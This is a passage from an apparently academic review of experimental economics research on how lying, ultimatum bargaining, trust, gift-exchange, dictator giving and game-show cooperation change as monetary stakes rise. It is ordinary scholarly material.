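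In a sender-receiver game that Leibbrandt and colleagues ran with Bangladeshi villagers, 66 percent of senders told the truth when the pot was 100 taka, slightly more than a day's income. When the pot was a hundred times larger and a successful lie could earn two and a half to three months' income, 47 percent still told the truth. This is a clear sign that some people who are honest over a small sum will lie for a large one, and that many others would need even more money or would not lie for any amount. But only 30 senders played for the large pot, and results from two levels of stakes cannot show whether honesty was levelling off or still falling.

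## The view that people protect their appearance of honesty

On this view, much of people's restraint in experiments on lying comes from concern about looking dishonest. Someone who rolls a one and claims a five, when a six pays most, may care less about self-respect than about how a six would look to the experimenter. A bigger claim looks more suspicious, so the discomfort of making it rises with the gain. Lying could therefore stay level as prizes grow, even among people who have little objection to lying itself.

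Abeler and colleagues tested whether suspicion matters by varying how believable it was to claim a lucky draw. Students drew a chip from an envelope in private and reported whether it paid £4 or £10. In one version 5 of the 50 chips paid £10, and in the other 30 did. Because the groups differed in size, about 131 students should have drawn a £4 chip in each version. Only 80 students reported £4 when £10 chips were rare, and 43 did when they were common. If nobody who drew £10 reported £4, 39 percent of the students with a £4 chip lied in the first version and 67 percent in the second.

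The lie earned £6 both times, so a fixed aversion to lying cannot explain the difference. Concern about being exposed as a liar can, because a claim of £10 is easier to believe when most people draw one. Envy could also explain it, since students may hate to leave with £4 when most others leave with £10. But in another experiment, Abeler and colleagues raised students' average estimate of how many others had claimed £10 from 41 to 62 percent. The share who claimed it themselves went from 55 to 49 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment was too small to detect effects much below 15 points, though models based on comparison with others typically predict larger effects.

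Eleven models could explain the 90 earlier studies, but only two of them also fit the new experiments. One of those experiments found less lying when the experimenter could see the true draw. In both models, people dislike lying and also dislike looking like liars. In one, they want the audience to believe that they told the truth this time, and in the other, that they are the kind of person who minds lying.

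### How the combined model produces partial lies

In the simplest version of the first model, a person who lies by reporting r has the utility

r − c − θ × L(r),

where c is the fixed cost of lying, L(r) is the share of liars among everyone who reports r, and θ is how much the person minds suspicion. An honest person avoids c but still pays θ × L(r), because the audience sees only the report. L(r) depends on what everybody else does. The more liars claim a six, the worse a six looks, and the model's solution is a set of choices that nobody wants to change given the suspicion those choices create.

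Abeler and colleagues solve the model for a die that pays its face value, with c set at 3 and θ spread evenly across the population from 0 to 12. In this solution, about 37 percent of the people who report a six are lying, as are 15 percent of those who report a five. Nobody lies to claim a four or less. The table shows what each report is worth to three people who rolled a one.

| Concern about suspicion (θ) | Admit to a 1 | Claim a 5 | Claim a 6 |
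|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.26 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.70 |

The first person claims a six, the second a five, and the third tells the truth. Across the whole range of θ, about 38 percent of people who roll a one claim a six, 18 percent claim a five and 44 percent are honest. Partial liars in this model care enough about suspicion to avoid claiming the top payoff, but not enough to report honestly.

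Both costs are needed to produce this pattern. If people cared only about the fixed cost, every liar would claim a six, since falsely claiming a five would carry the same cost. If they cared only about suspicion, the model would often predict the same report from everyone, which does not happen in the studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled.

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, and Khalmetski and Sliwka (2017), in *Disguising Lies*, developed similar models at about the same time. In both models, people differ in how much they mind lying but are equally averse to suspicion. The version that Abeler and colleagues work through instead assumes that everyone minds lying equally and that aversion to suspicion varies. Gneezy and colleagues also found that the top outcome was the most common lie, and that partial lies were more frequent when the experimenter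 could not check the outcome.

Partial lies still appear when everyone minds suspicion equally. If all liars claimed a six, a six could look so suspicious that some of them would do better claiming a five. According to Khalmetski and Sliwka, liars therefore spread their claims over the top few numbers until the extra money from a higher claim exactly offsets the extra suspicion. When people mind suspicion more, fewer of them lie, but the false claims spread over a wider range. A stronger fixed aversion to lying also reduces the number of liars, but it narrows the range, because a high claim looks less suspicious when fewer people lie.

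In the original Swiss die rolls, 27 percent of participants reported the second-highest payoff. When Khalmetski and Sliwka fitted their model to these data, its predictions for each number were typically off by about 2.6 percentage points. A version of the model without exposure concern was off by about 5.5 points.

People who really roll a six might claim less to avoid looking like liars, which casts doubt on the assumption, used in counting honest participants, that nobody lies to their own disadvantage. When only one person in ten draws the high payoff, Abeler and colleagues' model has two solutions, and in one of them about eight in ten of those who draw it report the low payoff. Such lies were absent when a computer recorded the draws, but they might still occur in private die rolls, where no record can show that a winner is honest.

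### Suspicion has to grow with the money

The combined model explains why people lie by less than they could, but it does not imply that lying stays constant as stakes rise. Suppose the die pays 10 per point instead of 1, while c and θ stay the same. Reporting a six after rolling a one then gains 50. The fixed cost is 3, and the loss from suspicion cannot exceed 12, because the share of liars cannot exceed 100 percent. With these payoffs, the model predicts that about 95 percent of participants report a six, and the standardised report rises from 0.23 to about 0.98.

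Khalmetski and Sliwka prove a similar result for their model, in which larger stakes always lead more people to lie. A six looks more suspicious as more liars claim it, which slows the increase but does not prevent it. Lying stays level only if people mind suspicion more when more money is involved.

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018), in *Lies in disguise – A theoretical analysis of cheating*, propose a cost with this property. In their model, people dislike appearing to cheat in proportion to the amount they appear to have taken. Suppose half of those who claim a six are honest and the others all rolled a two. A person who claims a six then appears to have taken an average of $2 when each point is worth $1, and $20 when each point is worth $10. The gain from each lie also rises tenfold, so the stakes cancel out of the decision, much as the size of the pot does in Fehr and Schmidt's model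 of fairness.

Khalmetski and Sliwka instead assume that people dislike lying more as the stakes grow, which can also keep the amount of lying the same or even reduce it. If people in an experiment lie no more when prizes are large, the result therefore does not show whether they worried more about how they looked or felt worse about lying.

### A worked example with rising stakes

Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, build a cost that grows with the claim into the decision to lie. A participant sees a number that pays m and can report one that pays n, and a multiplier x scales all the payoffs. The participant lies when

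U(xn) − U(xm) > k + V(xn) − b.

The left side is the satisfaction from the extra money. On the right, k is a fixed moral aversion to lying, V is a worry about reputation that grows with the claimed payoff, and b is the share of other people the participant believes are lying. Someone who thinks many others lie is less reluctant to lie. V depends on how much money the participant claims, whereas the suspicion in Abeler and colleagues' model depends on how many liars make the same claim.

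Suppose U equals the money itself and V equals half the claimed payoff. A lie from one to six gains 5x and loses 3x in reputation, for a net gain of 2x. A lie from four to six gains only 2x and loses the same 3x, for a net loss of x. Higher stakes therefore make the first lie more attractive and the second less so. They do not affect a lie from three to six, which gains 3x and loses 3x.

Le Maux and colleagues assume that k is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone believes that 30 percent of others lie, a person who draws a one lies when k is below 2x + 0.3. The table shows the share of people who would lie after each draw.

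| Number drawn | x = 0.05 | x = 0.10 | x = 0.15 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 35% | 40% | 45% | 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% | 46% |

Stakes triple between the first column and the third, but the average stays the same because people with low draws lie more while people with high draws lie less. An experimenter who saw only the group's reports might conclude that people ignore the stakes. At higher stakes, the two changes no longer cancel out, because the share of liars among people who draw a four or a five cannot fall below zero.

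The effect of higher stakes depends on how much people worry about their reputation. If V is a fixed fraction of the claimed payoff, higher stakes encourage a lie from m to n only when that fraction is below (n − m)/n, which is 5/6 for a lie from one to six and 1/6 for a lie from five to six. As stakes rise, every lie therefore becomes less attractive if the fraction is above 5/6 and more attractive if it is below 1/6. If the worry instead grows at an increasing rate with the claimed payoff, lying can first rise with the stakes and then fall.

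In Le Maux and colleagues' own experiment, people lied less at the highest payoffs, which fits a cost that grows with the claim. But the gap in lying between people who drew a one and those who drew a five stayed about the same at every payoff level. In the linear example, the gap should widen as payoffs rise, because a lie after drawing a one is worth 4x more than a lie after drawing a five, whatever the fraction. They infer that participants cared more about how far their number was from six than about its value in euros. They concede that they cannot tell whether reputation or something else, such as reluctance to take a large sum from the experimenter, made lying more costly.

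### Honesty without an audience

If people are honest because they want to look honest, they may stop being honest when the stakes are large and nobody can observe them. An employee may file accurate expense claims because an unusually large one would attract attention, but still take money from an account that nobody else knows about. In Abeler and colleagues' worked version of the combined model, 44 percent of people who roll a one tell the truth. Without the cost of suspicion, none of them would, because reporting a six gains them 5 and the fixed cost of lying is only 3. Nobody stays honest because that fixed cost is the same for everyone in this version. If some people minded lying much more than others, some would still tell the truth.

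Exposure concern includes both the fear of being suspected of lying and the fear of being proven to have lied. The combined model includes only the fear of suspicion, which a mind game does not remove. Kajackaite and Gneezy found that lying rose with the prize in the mind game, so their result suggests that fear of proof had kept some people from lying.

Defenders of internalised norms can reply that the audience may be imaginary, and that someone who gives up money to satisfy an imaginary audience has internalised a norm. People who are alone may picture how a claim would look to a parent, or to themselves a year later. Khalmetski and Sliwka allow for an observer who is the participant's future self.

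The strength of this reply depends on what the imagined audience knows. If it knows the roll, it knows that a claim of five is as false as a claim of six, so claiming the lower number cannot hide the lie. Its disapproval then works like a lying cost and can keep people honest in private. If the audience sees only the report, a modest lie might fool it. But if the audience is the participant's future self, the participant would have to forget the roll, which Abeler and colleagues think unlikely in the short time between rolling and reporting. People who claim a five to avoid suspicion are therefore more likely to have other people in mind.

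## Ultimatum games with up to a year's income

A responder in an ultimatum game doesn't report anything, so the fear of looking like a liar plays no part in the decision. The game mainly tests whether anger at a stingy offer has an upper limit or grows in step with the pot. Experimenters have used pots worth from a few hours' wages to about a year's income. The early experiments mostly found no effect of pot size, partly because proposers made too few stingy offers to test how responders would react.

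### The first experiments with larger pots

Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996), in *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games*, compared 48 pairs who played for $10, about the largest sum used in earlier experiments, with 50 pairs who played for $100. Some proposers won their role in a contest and others were assigned it at random. Neither offers nor refusals differed significantly between the $10 and $100 games.

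Cameron found much the same for proposers in Indonesia. In the second round they offered an average of 40 percent of 5,000 rupiah, 45 percent of 40,000 and 42 percent of 200,000, and chance could explain the differences.

Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in Slovakia in 1994 with pots of 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of average wages. Each participant played ten rounds against different opponents. The first round on its own works like a one-shot game, and it also showed no significant effect of stakes.

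| Experiment | Pot | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, random roles | $10 | 3 of 24 offers |
| Hoffman and colleagues, random roles | $100 | 5 of 27 offers |
| Cameron, second round | 5,000 rupiah (about two days' spending) | 8 of 26 offers |
| Cameron, second round | 40,000 rupiah (about 18 days' spending) | 3 of 34 offers |
| Cameron, second round | 200,000 rupiah (about three months' spending) | 3 of 29 offers |
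| Slonim and Roth, first round | 60 crowns | 3 of 14 offers below half |
| Slonim and Roth, first round | 300 crowns | 1 of 20 offers below half |
| Slonim and Roth, first round | 1,500 crowns | 4 of 15 offers below half |

Cameron's counts, which leave out responders who misunderstood the game, are the only ones in the table that suggest an effect. Refusals fell from 31 percent at the smallest pot to about 10 percent at the two larger ones, partly because proposers made fewer very low offers when the pot was large. When Cameron held the size of the offer constant, responders were still about 17 percentage points more likely to accept an offer from the largest pot than from the smallest. The evidence for this gap is thin, since it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a rise in acceptance but not a fall, and a joint test of all three pots found no significant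 difference.

In the Indonesian experiment, higher stakes made no difference to proposers but appear to have made responders more lenient, although researchers often cite it as evidence that stakes do not matter. The leniency was not uniform. One responder, who was among the lowest-spending students, refused 41,000 rupiah from the largest pot, a sum roughly equal to that student's monthly expenses.

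### Too few bad offers to refuse

The weakness in all these experiments is that proposers choose the offers and make few low ones. Nearly everybody accepts an equal split at any stake, so only low offers can show whether higher stakes change what responders accept. In the Slovak games, 626 of the 820 offers over all ten rounds were for at least 40 percent of the pot. In Cameron's second round, only three of the 37 proposers with the largest pot offered less than 20 percent.

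Suppose ten responders at each of two stakes receive a low offer, and the larger pot cuts their chance of refusing from 50 percent to 25 percent. On average, five would refuse at the smaller stake and two or three at the larger. The standard error of the difference is about 21 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference itself, so an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a halving of the refusal rate.

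The mix of offers can also change with the stakes, which distorts a simple comparison of refusal rates in either direction. In Indonesia the worst offers became rarer as the pot grew, so refusals would have fallen even if responders had not changed. In the first Slovak round, low offers became more common. Nobody playing for 60 crowns offered less than 30 percent, but five proposers with larger pots did, and responders refused four of those offers. Only one other responder at the two higher stakes refused an offer in that round. The lower offers may have hidden a greater willingness to accept among responders playing for more money.

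Experimenters can avoid waiting for low offers by asking every responder in advance for the smallest offer they would accept. Slonim and Roth report that Straub and Murnighan did this in 1995. The average minimum stayed at about 20 percent of the pot for pots from $10 to $100 and dropped below that only for imaginary pots of $1,000 and more. But participants had only a small chance of being paid, so the real pots were worth less than their stated amounts.

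### What ten rounds revealed in Slovakia

To collect more low offers, Slonim and Roth repeated the game for ten rounds, which gave them 548 offers below half, compared with 49 in the first round alone. The table shows how many of these offers responders refused.

| Share offered | 60 crowns | 300 crowns | 1,500 crowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 49.5% | 5 of 52 | 4 of 75 | 0 of 15 |
| 40 to 44.5% | 14 of 59 | 9 of 72 | 4 of 81 |
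| 35 to 39.5% | 11 of 27 | 3 of 31 | 0 of 13 |
| Below 35% | 10 of 18 | 22 of 59 | 17 of 46 |
| All offers below half | 40 of 156 (26%) | 38 of 237 (16%) | 21 of 155 (14%) |

The 548 decisions come from only 82 responders, some of whom refused far more readily than others. Slonim and Roth therefore fitted a model that accounts for the size of each offer and how often the same person refused other offers. Both larger pots reduced refusals significantly. According to the model, responders would refuse a 25 percent offer about 78 percent of the time when the pot was 60 crowns, but 33 percent of the time when it was 1,500.

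Responders refused about as often in late rounds as in early ones, and the difference in refusal rates between stakes stayed the same throughout. The first round alone had shown no clear effect of stakes because it contained too little data. Slonim and Roth confirmed this by generating 500 artificial data sets in which responders were more lenient with larger pots, by the amount they had estimated. An analysis of the first round alone detected the difference between the smallest and largest pots in less than 5% of these data sets, while an analysis of all ten rounds detected it in every one. The one-shot experiment by Hoffman and colleagues had groups of about the same size, so its null result for refusals is hardly evidence against an effect.

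The proposers did learn. In the first round, they offered an average of 45 percent of the 60-crown pot, 46 percent of the 300-crown pot and 42 percent of the 1,500-crown pot. These differences were not significant. Over the following rounds, offers stayed roughly level for the 60-crown pot and fell for the 300-crown pot. Most proposers with 1,500 crowns also lowered their offers, but a few who had started below 35 percent raised theirs, which kept the average from falling much.

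Slonim and Roth explain this with a simple learning model, in which players become more likely to repeat a move the more money it has earned them. In their simulations, proposers learned to offer less to responders who behaved like those at the two higher stakes and more to responders who behaved like those at 60 crowns, regardless of their starting offers. A modest difference in how often responders refuse can therefore produce a growing difference in offers without any change in players' sense of fairness.

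In the Slovak experiment, responders refused a given share less often as the stakes rose, contrary to the linear version of inequality aversion. But refusals fell less than they should have if anger had the same money value at every stake. Under the earlier formula, a responder who refuses 300 crowns out of 1,500 must value revenge for an offer of nothing at 500 crowns or more, and someone that angry would refuse any offer below 47 percent of a 60-crown pot.

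Few responders were that angry at the lowest stakes, where they turned down 14 of the 59 offers between 40 and 44.5 percent. Yet at the highest stakes they turned down 9 of the 16 offers between 20 and 24.5 percent. The comparison is rough, because those 16 offers may have come from a few proposers and gone to unusually stubborn responders. It suggests that anger grows with the pot, but more slowly.

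Three of the 22 responders who were offered 40 percent of the largest pot refused it once, each giving up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages.

### A thousandfold increase in India

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, dealt with both problems by designing the game to produce many low offers and raising the stakes far beyond those in the earlier experiments. Villagers in north-east India played for pots of 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. A day's wage there was about 100 rupees, according to *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, a meta-analysis by Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) that includes the experiment. The pots were therefore worth about 0.2, 2, 20 and 200 days' wages. With about 20 paid working days in a month, the third pot was worth about a month's income and the largest most of a year's.

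Andersen and colleagues expected too few unfair offers, so they worded the instructions to nudge proposers towards making them. Proposers offered a smaller share at each higher stake, although the amount in rupees still rose. Responders were less likely to refuse the same share when the pot was larger, and Andersen and colleagues conclude that refusal rates approach zero as stakes rise. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the paper, reports that in the two largest pots, responders refused more than a quarter of offers at about a month's income but only one of 24 at about a year's.

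This is the best evidence that a large enough sum can overcome negative reciprocity. Refusals fell at the higher stakes even though proposers offered smaller shares, which should have provoked more refusals. In Indonesia, by contrast, more generous offers accounted for part of the fall in refusals.

Responders refused one of the 24 offers made at the highest stakes, or 4 percent, but with so few games the true rate could be as high as about 21 percent. The experiment shows that refusals become much rarer when a year's income is at stake, but it cannot establish that they disappear.

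If responders knew that the instructions had encouraged low offers, they may have blamed proposers less for making them, which could have lowered refusals throughout the experiment. This would not explain why refusals fell as the pot grew, unless the excuse seemed better when more money was involved. The effect on proposers is harder to judge, because advice to keep more of the pot may be more persuasive when the pot is a year's income. The falling offers are therefore weaker evidence about fairness than the falling refusals.

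Responders refused a quarter of offers at a month's income, but this does not show that people will give up large sums to punish unfairness. Refusing 20 percent of the 2,000-rupee pot costs only about four days' wages, whereas refusing 20 percent of the 20,000-rupee pot costs about 40. The Slovak responders who refused 600 crowns gave up about three days' wages. Across the three countries, a fair number of people have given up a few days' pay to punish a stranger. Giving up a month's money or more seems to be rare, though Cameron's student did it.

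How far this carries over to richer people depends on whether responders react to the pot's size in dollars or its size relative to their income. In 1988 the economist Richard Thaler predicted that the smallest offer a responder would accept rises with the pot, but less than proportionally. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, report that he also expected this minimum to rise with the responder's wealth. The first prediction has held up well in Slovakia and India. If the second is right, a wealthy person might refuse a sum that a villager could not afford to turn down, and the pot's relative size would be the better guide.

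Few researchers are likely to repeat the experiment in its original form. The blog summary asks whether it is ethical to offer poor villagers the chance of a year's income and then nudge them towards offers that make them more likely to lose it.

### What fair offers reveal about proposers

Fear of refusal can also produce generous offers, so the table uses the Slovak refusal rates to show what a proposer with no interest in fairness should have offered. It is based on Slonim and Roth's fitted model, and the middle row is interpolated along their curve. An average of 50 percent means that the proposer would keep half the pot on average, after allowing for refusals.

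| Offer | 60 crowns: chance of refusal | 60 crowns: proposer's average | 1,500 crowns: chance of refusal | 1,500 crowns: proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 35% | 38% | 41% | 8% | 60% |
| 45% | 9% | 50% | 1.5% | 54% |

With 60 crowns at stake, the most profitable of the three offers is 45 percent, and an equal split, which hardly anybody refuses, earns about the same with less risk. A selfish proposer who knew how responders would react would therefore have made an offer that looked fair. With 1,500 crowns at stake, the most profitable of the three is 35 percent. Proposers actually began by offering 42 percent on average, which could reflect fairness, caution or a poor guess about what responders would accept.

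Offers that stay level as stakes rise therefore do not show that a norm of fairness has survived. Proposers may have been tempted to offer less because responders were more lenient, but held back out of caution. Karagözoğlu and Urhan explain that caution with theories from the 1950s and 1970s in which people take fewer risks as the sums grow, and with Kahneman and Tversky's finding that losses weigh more heavily than gains.

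Comparing proposers with dictators should show how much of the proposers' steadiness comes from caution. Larney and colleagues pooled 31 comparisons of low and high stakes with 3,233 participants, 13 from ultimatum games and 18 from dictator games. They left out experiments that used imaginary money or money participants had earned, or in which responders did not know the size of the pot. They measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the average offers at low and high stakes divided by the standard deviation of the offers. A positive value means people offered a smaller share at higher stakes.

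The average effect on ultimatum offers was 0.02 (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). The average effect on dictator offers was 0.14 (0.02 to 0.27). If offers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.14 is a drop of about 3 points, for example from 28 percent of the pot to 25.

Raising the stakes makes dictators slightly less generous but has no detectable effect on the average ultimatum offer. This is consistent with proposers keeping their offers up because they fear refusal. However, the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so Larney and colleagues describe it as suggestive.

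The averages also come mostly from small increases in fairly small sums. In half of the dictator comparisons the larger pot was worth $20 or less, and the typical increase was less than fivefold. Ultimatum experimenters were bolder, with a median top pot of $100 and a typical increase of tenfold. Larney and colleagues therefore checked whether bigger increases had bigger effects. For dictators they did, and the line that best fits the data is

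d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(high stake / low stake).

This gives an effect of about 0.20 for a tenfold increase and 0.44 for a hundredfold one. With the same standard deviation of 20 points, a hundredfold increase would reduce the average gift by about 9 points. The hundredfold estimate is uncertain because the only increases of that size come from two groups of 45 people in Bangladesh. The effect was −0.10 in one group and 1.10, the largest in the collection, in the other.

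For ultimatum offers, the line is almost flat, and without the Indian experiment it would slope slightly the other way. The Indian experiment found an effect of 0.27, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.62. A Taiwanese experiment with nearly 400 participants found almost the same effect, 0.25, after raising the pot only from about two hours' wages to ten, and its interval also just includes zero. It is too early to conclude that no amount of money changes what proposers offer.

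Larney and colleagues did not study responders, and they point out that high stakes might still make people less willing to refuse. Their near-zero result for ultimatum games is therefore compatible with the fall in refusals in Slovakia and India. It does not show that stakes are irrelevant to the ultimatum game, because it excludes responders, whose behaviour changes most.

Karagözoğlu and Urhan survey more kinds of bargaining and sharing games, including some with imaginary payoffs, and reach no firm verdict. Some experimenters found an effect after raising the pot from $1 to $6, while others found none between $200 and $20,000. Karagözoğlu and Urhan attribute much of the disagreement to small samples and to caution and cost pushing behaviour in opposite directions. They recommend that experimenters record participants' income, attitude to risk and concern for fairness, so that the effects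 of each can be separated. They also suggest studying television game shows, where the sums far exceed a research budget, although researchers can't control the conditions as they can in a laboratory.

*Hyper altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* partly fills the gap in the evidence on dictator games. This later experiment asked people how much of a lottery prize they would give to charity, with prizes of €5, €100 and €1,000 and about 170 people at each level. The most generous donations disappeared when the prize was large. The groups were several times the size of those in most earlier high-stakes games, but a charity is a more sympathetic recipient than an anonymous student, and many people who would give it half of €5 may never have felt that they owed it an equal share.

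## Trust, sharing and theft with large sums

Trustees and dictators have no reason to fear a refusal, so that fear cannot explain their generosity as it can explain a proposer's. Their choices should therefore show more directly whether people stay generous when it costs them more.

Few experimenters have tested honesty and reciprocity with large sums. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin of 162 trust experiments with more than 23,000 participants. It found no effect of stakes, but only eight of the experiments used more than $25, and only one of those eight guaranteed participants their earnings.

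### Trust games in rural Bangladesh

In *Does stake size matter in trust games*, Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson gave senders in Bangladeshi villages 40, 200 or 1,000 taka, in groups of 64, 59 and 62. At the time of a later experiment in rural Bangladesh, 10,000 taka was about five months of household income. At that rate, 1,000 taka was about two weeks' income and 40 taka about half a day's. Both sums were probably worth more relative to income during the trust game, when incomes were lower. The experimenters tripled whatever was sent, so a receiver could get up to 3,000 taka, or about six weeks' income.

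Senders passed on a significantly smaller share as the stakes rose. But even at 1,000 taka, few sent nothing, and most senders and receivers gave up a substantial fraction.

*Trust and Religion*, by Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson, reports a related experiment with 200 taka that gives an idea of the usual amounts. Interviewers visited heads of household and turned their backs while each sender put money in an envelope. The researchers tripled the money and sent it to a receiver in a nearby village. Senders passed on 46 percent of their money on average, and receivers returned 46 percent of the tripled sum. Only 5 percent of receivers returned nothing.

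Sending money is also risky. In this experiment senders passed on an average of 92 taka and receivers returned an average of 134, so senders gained on average, but only 38 percent of them came out ahead. Someone might take that risk with half a day's income but not with two weeks' income, even if they thought strangers were equally trustworthy in both cases. The fall in the share sent is therefore weak evidence that higher stakes erode a norm.

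Senders may also have had motives other than trust. In *Trust, Trust Games and Stated Trust*, Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson asked villagers to explain their choices, and the most common answer was fear of punishment, in this life or after it, for not being generous enough. People who believe this aren't playing a one-shot game, because they expect even an anonymous choice to have later consequences. Their generosity is closer to strategic cooperation than to an internalised norm, and an experimenter can't offer them enough money to outweigh the punishment they expect after death.

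Receivers take no such risk, so the share they return is a better test of positive reciprocity. Two later summaries differ on whether higher stakes changed this share. Karagözoğlu and Urhan report no effect. Fehr, Tougareva and Fischbacher, in *Do high stakes and competition undermine fair behaviour*, report that trustworthiness fell along with trust, although both remained high.

The summaries may measure returns differently. Suppose senders pass on 50 percent of a small endowment and 40 percent of a large one, and receivers return 46 percent of the tripled sum in both cases. The amount returned then falls from 69 to 55 percent of the sender's endowment, only because senders passed on a smaller share.

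Experiments elsewhere have found no general decline in trustworthiness. According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, Naef and Schupp gave German senders €10 or €100. The senders passed on averages of €5.16 and €49.90, about half in each case, and receivers were equally trustworthy at both stakes. In *Trust building among strangers*, Ho and Weigelt (2005) found that people in the United States, China and Singapore became more trusting and more trustworthy when the stakes rose tenfold, although most still kept the whole gain when they had the chance. But their game had several stages, so players may have had a strategic reason to keep the exchange going.

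### Wages and effort in Moscow

In the trust game, nobody competes to be the person trusted. Fehr, Tougareva and Fischbacher added competition in a series of experiments with 120 students in Moscow in 1994. In each session, six employers publicly offered wages, and nine workers competed to accept them. Each worker who got a job then chose an effort level between 0.1 and 1. The payoffs, in an experimental currency, were

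employer: (120 − wage) × effort

worker: wage − cost of effort − 20.

Minimum effort cost the worker nothing, an effort of 0.5 cost 6 and full effort cost 18. The game lasted ten rounds, but workers and employers never learned who their partners were, so a worker could not build a reputation for hard work. A selfish worker would therefore accept any wage above 20 and make the minimum effort, and competition for jobs should push wages down to about 20.

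Participants earned 2 US cents per unit of the currency in one set of sessions and 20 cents in the other. At the higher rate they took home $40 to $50 for about two hours, while the median participant's income was slightly less than $17 a month.

Employers paid about the same at both stakes, typically around three times the predicted wage. Most seem to have paid well because it made workers try harder, so the high wages don't show that they were generous. An employer who pays 20 and gets minimum effort earns 100 × 0.1 = 10, while one who pays 60 and gets an effort of 0.3 earns 60 × 0.3 = 18. When Fehr and colleagues ran a version in which workers had no choice about effort, at normal stakes only, 86 percent of wages were below 40.

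The workers had no such reason to repay a good wage. Their average effort hardly changed with the stakes, and Fehr and colleagues conclude that a tenfold increase had little effect on reciprocity. Their regression suggests a somewhat larger effect. An extra 20 units of wages was associated with about 0.18 more effort at normal stakes, but only about 0.08 more at high stakes. Workers on low wages made slightly more effort at high stakes and workers on high wages made less, which roughly cancelled out. The workers were therefore no more selfish overall, but their effort depended less on how well the employer had treated them. The size of this change is uncertain because there were only four sessions at each stake.

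Each kind act also cost much less than the total earnings suggest. At the higher rate, full effort cost a worker $3.60, or about six days of the median income, and an effort of 0.5 cost about two days' income. The experiment shows that many people will repay kindness when it costs them a few days' income at a time, but not that they would give up two months' income in a single choice.

In the experiment in *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment* (2008), 120 South African high school students played a public goods game once, in groups of three. Each player decided how much to pay into a shared fund that benefited the whole group. Here too, raising the stakes fivefold had no significant effect on how much they contributed or how much they punished one another.

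### Giving and taking five months' income

Dictators have no kindness to repay, so any money they give reflects generosity or a sense of fairness. Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim (2015), in *On the redistribution of wealth in a developing country*, asked villagers in Bangladesh to divide either 100 taka, about a day's earnings, or 10,000 taka, about five months of household income. Some dictators could give money to another person, and others could take the other person's money.

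Karagözoğlu and Urhan report that the other person's average share fell from 27 percent of the small sum to 18 percent of the large one, a difference that chance could explain. Equal splits fell from 21 percent of choices to 9.5 percent. These averages combine two versions of the game, giving and taking, which had very different results. The table's figures for taking are estimates, calculated from the other averages by assuming that the two versions had equal numbers of dictators.

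| Version | Other person's share of 100 taka | Other person's share of 10,000 taka |
|---|---|---|
| Giving | 25% | 3.7% |
| Taking | about 29% | about 32% |
| Both | 27% | 18% |

Sharing almost disappeared at the high stake when dictators had to give money away, but when they had to take it, they left about as large a share as at the low stake. One explanation is that people think it is acceptable to keep a windfall but wrong to take the same money from someone else, and more wrong as the sum grows. Dictators in the taking version still took roughly two-thirds of the money at either stake. The hundredfold estimate in the dictator-game meta-analysis also comes from these two small groups.

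A Danish experiment by Bellemare and colleagues, which Karagözoğlu and Urhan also describe, had more participants but much smaller stakes. In the first of three games, 142 dictators could give up 4 kroner to raise another player's payment from 22 kroner to 48. The amounts were twice as large in the second game and four times as large in the third, so each krone given up always gained the other player 6.50. Most dictators became more selfish as the amounts rose, even though the largest sacrifice was only 16 kroner.

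### A prisoner's dilemma on television

Researchers usually cannot afford to offer people in rich countries several months' income, but television producers can. In the final of the British game show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

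In *Split or Steal*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) analysed 574 choices from 287 episodes broadcast between 2007 and 2009. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the largest £100,150, when median UK earnings were about £397 a week. Chance largely determined the size of the jackpot, so large prizes did not simply go to a different kind of contestant. In an earlier American show, *Friend or Foe?*, contestants built the prize by answering questions, and researchers found no effect of its size on cooperation.

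Overall, 53 percent of the British contestants chose to split. The rate was 73 percent for jackpots of up to £500, fell to about 45 percent as jackpots grew, and then stayed roughly level. Van den Assem and colleagues found no statistically significant trend above £1,500, a range from about a month's pay to nearly five years' pay. Only 38 contestants played for more than £50,000, so a moderate further decline at the highest stakes could have gone undetected.

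One would expect a fall followed by a long plateau if some people give in to a fairly small temptation and others hold out against a very large one. But the temptation is smaller than the jackpot, because splitting costs a contestant half the jackpot if the other player splits and nothing if the other player steals. If 45 percent of opponents split, the average cost is 0.45 × 0.5, or 22.5 percent of the jackpot, which is £4,500 for a jackpot of £20,000. A contestant who is sure that the other will steal loses no money by splitting and can look generous on national television.

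The television audience could also explain the high rate of cooperation for small jackpots, since some contestants may steal only when the money seems worth looking bad for. How much money that takes appears to depend on the setting. Contestants playing for sums like £400, which is large by laboratory standards, cooperated more than people usually do in laboratory games for much less. Van den Assem and colleagues call this the "big peanuts" effect, in which a few hundred pounds seems trivial next to jackpots of tens of thousands.

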